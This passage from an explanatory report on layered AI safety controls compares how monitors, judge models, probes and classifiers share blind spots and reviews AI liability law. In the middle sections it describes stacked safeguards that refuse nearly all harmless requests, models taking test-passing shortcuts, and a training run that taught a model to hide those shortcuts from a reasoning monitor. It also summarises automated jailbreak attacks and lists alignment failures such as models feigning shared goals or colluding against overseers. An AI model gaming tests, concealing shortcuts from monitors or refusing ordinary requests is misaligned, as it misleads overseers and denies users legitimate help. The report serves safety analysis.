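The rules also did much worse on material their developers had not used to refine them. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the test's three sets, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of these sets and added rules after seeing failures in the other. On the third set, which covered cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. A control with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions that a judge misses, even if the two failed independently.

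All three sets came from the project that built the rules. Yang also tested the rules and judges on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 means the misses overlap totally and 1 means they are independent, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, while the rules paired with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. A judge's misses still overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's, but they were far from independent.

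Even in the main test, Yang concludes only that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges. The rules and Opus both missed just seven of the same cases, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate.

A rented judge can also change without notice. Yang requested Opus 5 throughout, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions, and in 36 of those the only sign was a log field naming the model. Such a switch can change the error rates. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 4 harmless ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly blocked 76, although Yang also delivered the actions differently in that run. The judges' misses remained correlated, but a company that had budgeted using one model's error rates would have been wrong about the other.

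### Judges from different companies

Using a second judge from another company did not help much. When Yang counted referrals as misses, pairs that included a DeepSeek model were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, compared with between 1.22 and 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found shared errors in three sets of results, the largest covering 349 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, two models from different companies chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies' models had no publicly stated connection.

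Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key, which push every model toward the same answer. A buyer who replaces a weak second judge with a stronger one may therefore get fewer misses from it, but a larger share of those misses may be ones the first judge also makes.

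For safety controls, the important measure of overlap is how often two controls miss the same attack. This differs from how often two models choose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, where both can be wrong and still disagree. Two judges that can only block or allow always agree when both are wrong about a dangerous action, because the only possible error is to allow it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models that each labeled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

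effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If the company paid for a thousand judges with the same correlation, they would still be worth fewer than 2.6 votes, because the result cannot exceed 1 / ρ.

The 2.18 effective votes cannot be compared with Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers. Effective votes measure how much an average or majority opinion gains from more judges, while the layers measure how much gets past a group in which any member can block.

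*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models were worse at overseeing models whose errors were more similar to their own. A coding assistant built on one company's model could therefore still share blind spots with a judge from another company, though the overlap may be worse if the same model does both jobs.

### A probe and a classifier

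Anthropic's research supports combining different methods. Cunningham and colleagues compared an activation probe with two separate classifiers, one built on Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model a third of its size. They measured how similarly each pair ranked a set of jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they were. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less similar than those from the two classifiers, although all three were trained on the same pool of examples.

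That probably explains why adding the probe to the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than adding the smaller classifier, which helped only modestly. For a company that runs its own model, the probe is therefore both cheaper and more useful as a second check.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report how often two controls miss the same attack. Two controls can rank most conversations differently and still miss the same few attacks. They also chose the weight of each control using the same attacks they used to measure the results, which makes any combination look slightly better than it is. This probably made little difference for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

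### Three meanings of "failing together"

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed protected a language model with seven safeguards and attacked them with automated methods. The safeguards were two filters on the text of the request, a guard model, two activation probes, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that runs the model on altered copies of the request and follows the majority result. The main tests used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is fairly easy to attack.

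The researchers point out that "failing together" can mean three things, each of which needs its own test.

| Meaning | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful subjects get past both safeguards | Attack each safeguard separately, with new wording each time | Correlations were no higher than between repeated attacks with no safeguard |
| The same prompt gets past both safeguards | Give every safeguard the same 800 prompts | Four of the seven almost never changed the outcome |
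| The whole system fails | Attack all the safeguards at once | Six safeguards let through more attacks than their separate results predicted |

In the first test, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out the guard model. Because the attack involves chance, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran it repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. The successes of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The most similar pair of safeguards exceeded this by only 0.026, well within the variation between runs, so the correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

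The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, and this overlap seems to come mostly from the requests themselves. Vicuna readily answers some harmful requests and tends to refuse others, whichever safeguard is present. Adjusting for how hard it was to get each request answered removed 71% of the correlation.

Correlations between failures can mislead when a control blocks almost nothing or almost everything. In the second test, one text filter and one probe had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. That correlation is not evidence that they share a blind spot. In the first test, the guard model's correlations with the other controls were close to zero because it blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare. A company should therefore check how much each control blocks before interpreting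 a correlation.

### What the combined system let through

The attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 3% of the time against the guard model. Against each of the other six safeguards, it succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. Multiplying those six rates would suggest that the six together let through only 14% of attacks.

That calculation is wrong because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. By the same method, six safeguards that did nothing would appear to cut the success rate from 74% to 16%.

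Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting the harmful requests that had got past all six safeguards in separate attacks, which gave an expected success rate of 47% against the six together. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with 65% against the best safeguard alone. They also attacked four pairs, and no pair let through less than its stronger member did alone. A company that already had the stronger safeguard in any of these pairs would have gained no measurable protection by buying the other.

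Together, the seven safeguards, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks, too close to the guard's own 3% to show that the other six helped. The guard was weaker against a second kind of attack, which succeeded 19% of the time despite making about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. The study does not report how all seven would have done against that attack, so the other six might be more useful there.

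### More false refusals than predicted

The extra safeguards greatly increased refusals of legitimate users' requests. Without any safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. The guard model alone raised this to 26, and the added instruction alone raised it to 39, the most of any single safeguard. Many requests were refused under several safeguards. Counting each of these requests once, the predicted total for the complete system was 60 refusals, but it refused 83.

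When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, the model had answered 23 of those requests under every one. The probable cause is that some safeguards change what the others process. For example, the added instruction makes the model more cautious, and the method that uses altered copies then takes a majority vote among these more cautious answers.

The usual formula for combined false positives doesn't account for interactions between controls, because it assumes that each control makes the same decision whether or not the others are present. If the seven controls had refused requests independently, the formula would have predicted 81 refusals. Their overlap should have reduced this to 60, but the interactions raised the actual total above 81.

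The harmless requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. On a separate set of 400 requests that tests for excessive caution, the complete system refused 398, while Vicuna alone refused about 16%. Few businesses could use a system that refuses this often, even if it missed no harmful requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama 2, another small model from 2023, which refuses much more readily. Together, the seven safeguards stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with the predicted 1.3%. The pair correlations varied too much to interpret because so few attacks succeeded.

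### Why the studies reach different results

Yang found that rules and a judge failed almost independently, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that was clearly useful. The findings differ partly because the studies counted failures differently. Yang recorded only whether each control stopped an action. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a failure when a prompt got past the safeguard and the model gave a harmful answer. Every safeguard's result therefore depended partly on the same model, which tends to make the results similar.

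The studies also used different attacks. Yang tested every control against the same actions, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack adjusted its prompts to each safeguard. The text filters and probes they tested stopped almost nothing against that attack. Yang's rules might also do much worse against an attacker who had studied them.

Yang says that the correlations between judges match the range of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. This is weak support because, according to the revised study, attacks on different safeguards in the earlier version could repeat the same random choices, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were.

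The two studies also differ on how much of the overlap comes from some cases being harder than others. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how the study measures difficulty and counts referrals. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure is 71% for Vicuna and 34% for Llama 2. Neither study can establish whether the remaining overlap comes from the controls themselves.

The results for probes are easier to reconcile. Cunningham and colleagues found Anthropic's probe useful, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked none of the attacks designed to get past them on Vicuna. Anthropic's probe uses more information, since it reads every layer and also covers the answer. The attacks used to compare it with the classifiers also came from earlier tests, so none were designed to evade it. Later attacks on Anthropic's production system don't show how well the probe itself resists attack, because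 its contribution could not be separated from the classifier's.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Weight-level controls may also fail together, but there is less evidence about them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They reasoned about when each would fail and ran no experiments. They considered seven conditions:

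- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost or loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

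| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and the model learns to give answers that rate highly | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
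| Representation engineering | Developers find and change activations linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI systems, which learn from the combined results | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and easy to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Combining them may give much less protection than combining three techniques that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because debate may expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Both still depend on good behavior carrying over to new situations, as does every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

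These counts are rough guides because they give all seven conditions equal weight and don't account for how likely each one is. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table marks iterated amplification as safe from pretense and cooperation between AI systems, but according to the text, it may be prone to both.

### Training that weakens a monitor

Dung and Mai warn that combining representation engineering with training might teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest. One control would then damage another, because misbehavior would be harder to detect. Google has observed a related effect in a model's written reasoning.

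Models sometimes take shortcuts, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. A monitor can often detect these by reading the model's reasoning, where the model may mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally subjected this reasoning to a penalty for shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. A monitor that searched for those terms would have made the training appear to work. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

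Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed 112 before the training and about 459 after it. Multiplying the two controls' original miss rates could not have predicted this increase, because the training changed the monitor's miss rate.

The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, but a similar run supports Google's explanation. In that second run, the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

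Google avoids the problem by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that does train on the reasoning needs a second way to find shortcuts, such as inspecting the finished programs. It should compare the monitor's results with those of the second method before and after training.

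## How the position of a control affects legal liability

Someone hurt when a safety control fails may sue the company that trained the model, the company that built the product, or both. The outcome depends largely on who could have prevented the harm and at what cost. Courts have decided little about AI so far, but older tests from accident law already cover both questions.

### What a cheap control changes

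In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. In symbols, the precaution is due when

B < P · L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the loss, and P is the probability. If a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction.

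The formula for the expected cost per request leads to almost the same rule, with the costs of false positives and computing included in B. The main difference is that L includes strangers' losses, while a company estimating h for its own budget may count only what it expects to pay.

A cheaper control lowers B, the burden of taking the precaution, so due care requires it at a lower risk. Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate and a wrongly blocked request costs $1. Per million requests, Anthropic's earlier pair of checks then costs about $3,100 ($2,370 in computing and $730 in wrongly blocked requests), while the cascade with a probe costs about $583. For a harm that would cost $10 million, due care requires the earlier pair if it prevents at least one such harm per 3.2 billion requests, and the cascade if it prevents at least one per 17 billion.

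A company may be liable for omitting a control even if its competitors omit it too. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 businesses rent a model with a weakness that its developer could repair for $200,000. Separate filters would cost each business $5,000, or $5 million in total, so the developer should make the repair. If a cloud provider then offers a suitable filter for $100 a year, protecting all 1,000 businesses costs $100,000 a year, which is cheaper than the repair if they need the filters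 for less than two years.

The third test applies to products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A control that already works in a similar product is good evidence that an alternative was practical, but the injured person still has to show that it would have helped in this case. The alternative must also leave the product usable, which rules out designs like the seven combined safeguards that refused nearly every request in a test of excessive caution.

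Some states do not require the plaintiff to prove that an alternative design was available. In California, the company may have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks, and Florida courts ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

### Who answers for which control

The party that can change a control is usually the easiest to blame for its failure.

| Control | Who can change it | What a court might ask |
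|---|---|---|
| Training data and refusal training | The model's developer | Would different training have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost? |
| Activation probe | Whoever runs the model | Was a proven method available? |
| Input and output checks | The developer, the cloud provider or the business, depending on the check | Who chose the settings, and did anyone switch the check off? |
| Limits on an agent's tools | The business that builds the product | Why could the agent reach the victim's system? |
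| Review of stored conversations | Whoever stores or reviews them | What happened after a conversation was flagged? |

A business that switches off a filter will find it hard to blame the model for what gets through. Microsoft requires approval to turn off its standard filters, which leaves a record of the business's request. A business that removes checks by accident could also be negligent, for instance if it attaches new checks to an agent without noticing that they replace the model's own.

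The developer can still be liable even if a customer could have added a check, because more than one company can be liable for the same injury and the developer chose the default settings. If the maker of the coding assistant rents a model that readily writes attack code and gives it a scanner that can reach any website, the victim of an intruder who used the assistant could reasonably argue that both companies are liable.

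Companies sued over a cyberattack carried out with an AI system would probably answer that the intruder committed the crime. American courts sometimes accept that someone else's deliberate crime relieves a defendant of liability, but they are less likely to do so when the crime was foreseeable. A developer that built a classifier to stop cyberattacks would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

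### The EU's new rules for defective products

In the EU, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) explicitly extends this rule to software. Member countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

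Software counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The maker of the coding assistant would therefore be liable for the whole assistant, including the model it rents. The model's developer could also be liable. According to a European Parliament summary, the maker of a defective component is responsible when the component made the product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company.

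A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety caused a defect, the manufacturer therefore can't excuse it by showing that it arose after the sale. This matters most for external classifiers, because a known jailbreak that the developer could block within days is harder to excuse than a weakness that only a new training run would fix.

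A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect. A cheap new control can gradually raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, but it does not immediately make every rival product defective.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could include a company that fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. The original manufacturer remains liable for damage caused by parts the change did not affect.

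The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in the software, but its developers cannot. A business that chooses a free model may therefore save on fees but take on all the liability for the weights. The exemption does not apply when a developer supplies the software commercially, for instance by charging for it.

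The directive covers only part of the coding assistant's risk, because only people, not companies, can claim compensation. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. If an intruder used the assistant to break into a company's network, the company would need some other legal basis for a claim. Customers whose data the intruder copied could not claim under the directive for the loss of privacy alone. A person whose family photos the intruder destroyed might be able to claim under it if there was no backup.

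Medically recognized psychological harm counts as damage under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so the directive could apply to chatbots that harm vulnerable users. The manufacturer might respond that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. A claimant would have to connect the injury to a defect in the software, such as a missing check on conversations about self-harm.

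### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, another EU law, sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on that model, and the deployer, or the organization that uses the system. The coding assistant's maker is a system provider, and a software firm whose staff use the assistant is a deployer.

Since August 2025, model providers have had to give documentation to the businesses that build on their models. Providers of the most powerful models also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026.

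The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, divide responsibility more finely. The provider must build in record-keeping and human oversight, while the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. An ordinary coding assistant is not in a high-risk category, so the model provider's duties matter more to its maker.

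A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a safety restriction usually takes far less, so a company could do it without taking on a model provider's duties. It might still count as a manufacturer under the liability directive, where the added risk matters more than the amount of computing used.

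The AI Act does not itself give injured people compensation, but it works together with the Product Liability Directive. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes that the directive includes presumptions of defect and duties to disclose evidence. A court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.

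### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed American ruling so far concerns Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what happened or who was responsible.

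The companies argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treats the app as a product to the extent that the claims concern its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. Controls for all three would sit outside the model's weights and be fairly cheap to add.

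The judge also found that the app's maker had a duty of care, because it had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The companies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim, but the judge was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Google remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. The judge explained that using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough to keep Google in the case. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and provided cloud services tailored to the app. A provider of ordinary cloud computing would therefore have a better defense than one that helps design the product.

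Later courts have little further guidance because the case ended without a trial. The court dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

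Courts in other cases also tend to examine individual features. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes them asking whether a particular warning, default setting or safeguard resembles something product law already covers. Even a company that eventually wins such a case may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments long before trial.

### Raine v. OpenAI

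Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges in unusual detail that a control detected a problem without stopping it.

OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

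If this is accurate, the choice of threshold can't explain the failure, because even a threshold of 90% would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to act. The classifier was already running, so the burden of acting on its flags would have been mostly false positives and staff time. The comparison with copyright also helps the family's argument for an alternative design, since it suggests OpenAI could block an answer when it wanted to, but it doesn't show which response would have been best. Ending a conversation with a suicidal person might do harm, so directing the person to a human counselor could be the better alternative.

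The complaint also cites two tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. A developer that knows this would struggle to defend a control that checks each message separately.

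OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family must prove causation as well as carelessness, so they could show that OpenAI should have acted on the flags and still lose.

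The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) deals with coordinating the Raine case and similar lawsuits as a single proceeding. The judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, the judge refused to pause the lawsuit for the state proceedings, a procedural decision reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

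State governments have made a different argument. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. These are allegations too, but they show that advertising a control can create its own legal risk. A company that multiplied the miss rates of overlapping controls and published the result could face a similar accusation.

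### Whether logs help or hurt a defendant

A company might conclude from the Raine case that it is safer not to record flags. A log can show that the company knew about a danger, when it found out, and that it did nothing. Evidence that it knew can also raise damages. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family's amended complaint accuses OpenAI of relaxing its safeguards in the months before Adam's death, which moves the case toward a claim of intentional misconduct.

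But negligence also covers what a company should have known. A developer that could have detected self-harm cheaply but chose not to might seem as careless as one that ignored its flags. Avoiding logs gives more protection against claims that require actual knowledge, such as aiding and abetting. In the Garcia ruling, the judge cited earlier cases in which a bank's disregard of "red flags" on an account was not enough to show such knowledge. In another case, allegations that a bank's own investigator had looked into the account were enough. By analogy, an automatic flag that nobody read is weaker evidence of knowledge than an employee's written report about it.

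Logs can also support the defense. OpenAI relies on Adam's full chat history for its claim that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help, and without those records it would have little evidence to counter the flags. In the EU, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence. In the United States, a company that deletes records after it should have expected a lawsuit risks a penalty from the court.

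A flag does not prove danger, but a lawyer may show a jury one ignored flag without mentioning thousands of mistaken ones. Twenty flags a week from the same account are harder to dismiss, although a novelist writing fiction might also trigger that many. A company can prepare for such a case by recording its false-positive rate and its reasons for choosing a threshold.

A company is in the worst legal position when it collects flags without deciding how to respond to them. Suppose a service flags 5,000 conversations a week and its staff can read 500. The other 4,500 protect nobody and are evidence against the company. To have a response on record for every flag, the company could raise the threshold for human review and have the software respond automatically to flags below it, for example by showing a crisis line or switching to a more cautious model.

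Reviewing conversations creates its own legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI therefore misled them about their privacy. So a company that plans to have people read flagged conversations should tell its users beforehand.

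### California's laws and the White House accord

Three California laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 affect controls at different positions. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If a business's agent attacks a stranger's website, for example, the business can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the developer was partly at fault.

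SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect after Adam Raine's death. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it probably doesn't cover the coding assistant. A company whose product is covered can no longer argue that a check for suicidal messages is too expensive.

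SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents to the state, and the biggest of these developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Victims can't sue under SB 53, but their lawyers can compare a developer's published promises with what it did.

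The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Breaking a voluntary commitment doesn't make a company liable to an injured person, but a shared standard could help a jury decide what a careful developer would do, and an auditor's warning could become evidence of what the developer knew.

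### Contracts and insurance

Companies can use contracts to shift these losses to one another. AWS's terms make customers responsible for inputs and outputs, and a business that chooses Microsoft's asynchronous filter for speed may lose some protection against copyright claims.

A contract binds only the companies that agreed to it, so a stranger injured by the product can still sue any of them. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, but it can agree not to recover its losses from a small software supplier.

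Such terms can leave the cost with a company that could not have prevented the harm. Suppose the coding assistant's maker pays $60,000 a year for its model, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a defect in the weights leads to a $2 million judgment against the maker, it can recover only $60,000 from the developer and must pay the other $1.94 million itself. The developer is the only party that can retrain the model, but it has little financial reason to do so. A small customer can rarely negotiate a better limit, but it can choose a supplier partly on these terms and restrict what its own tools can reach.

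A business's insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI system. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest of them to a general liability policy can refuse claims for injury or damage arising from generative AI. Some insurers sell separate AI policies, so a business should check whether its ordinary policy contains an exclusion and what a separate policy would cover.

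Insurers have good reason to be careful, because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. If every claim would come from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is still 10 claims, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Once insurers have enough claims to know which controls reduce losses, they could charge less to customers with those controls, as they do for buildings with sprinklers.

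### How far liability can set the level of safety

The best argument for relying on liability is that it makes companies take harm to strangers into account. A developer that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to buy every control that costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer also knows its own costs better than a regulator does, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite the law each time a control becomes cheaper.

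Lawsuits have put pressure on social media companies. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held prominent companies liable for harm to minors. Meta reached a major settlement in August. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that this settlement may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI.

Courts also limit who can recover damages. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that an appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. Institutions that cannot sue successfully may therefore bear some of the cost of a harmful product.

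Many victims never sue. A company hit by a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used an AI model, or which one. Suppose a control costs $300,000 and would prevent $1 million in expected harm, but only one victim in ten can prove a claim. The control would save the developer only $100,000 in expected damages, so the developer has a financial reason not to buy it. Courts can partly correct this with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, but these usually require especially bad conduct.

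The problem is worse for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A control that halves the risk prevents $50 million in expected harm a year but saves the developer only $250,000 in expected payments. If the control costs $1 million a year, the developer loses money on it, even though it is worth far more to society than it costs. Requiring insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover losses that large.

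Lawsuits can also push companies toward blocking too much. The family of someone who dies has a strong reason to sue, while a biologist who can't get an answer usually looks elsewhere. A jury considering one terrible miss will not see the thousands of legitimate users whom a stricter threshold would have blocked. Those users are part of the burden under Hand's test, but the company has to measure the false positives and explain them to the jury.

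Courts are also slow. Twenty months after Adam Raine's death, his family's case is still undecided, and the model involved is several generations old. A government can act much faster, as the June 2026 export-control directive showed, but that speed led to a model being suspended for everyone.

Liability works best when the victim is identifiable, the harm can be traced to the product, and the company can afford to pay. Harm to a chatbot's own users often meets these conditions, because the conversations survive as evidence. Attacks on strangers meet them less often, and a catastrophe may meet none of them. Governments therefore have a stronger case for requiring tests, audits and specific controls in advance for those risks.

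## Deciding which controls are worth paying for

Courts judge a safety control after something has gone wrong, but a company has to choose its controls beforehand, usually on a limited budget. A new control is worth buying if the harm it prevents would cost more than the control does. This counts only harm that the existing controls would have let through, so a control's score when tested on its own can be a poor guide to its value.

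### The rule for adding one more control

The rule comes from comparing a company's expected costs with and without the new control. Suppose the company receives N requests, of which a share π are harmful, and its existing controls, including the model's own refusals, miss a share m of the harmful ones. If each miss does harm h, the misses cost N · π · m · h in total. A new control that stops a share s of these misses is worth adding when

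N · π · m · s · h > N · (c + d) + N · (1 − π) · f · b + K

The right side contains the new control's costs from the formula for the expected cost per request, except that f now counts only legitimate requests that the existing system would have answered. Dividing the right side by the number of extra harmful requests the control stops gives the break-even harm, the harm per case at which the control just covers its costs.

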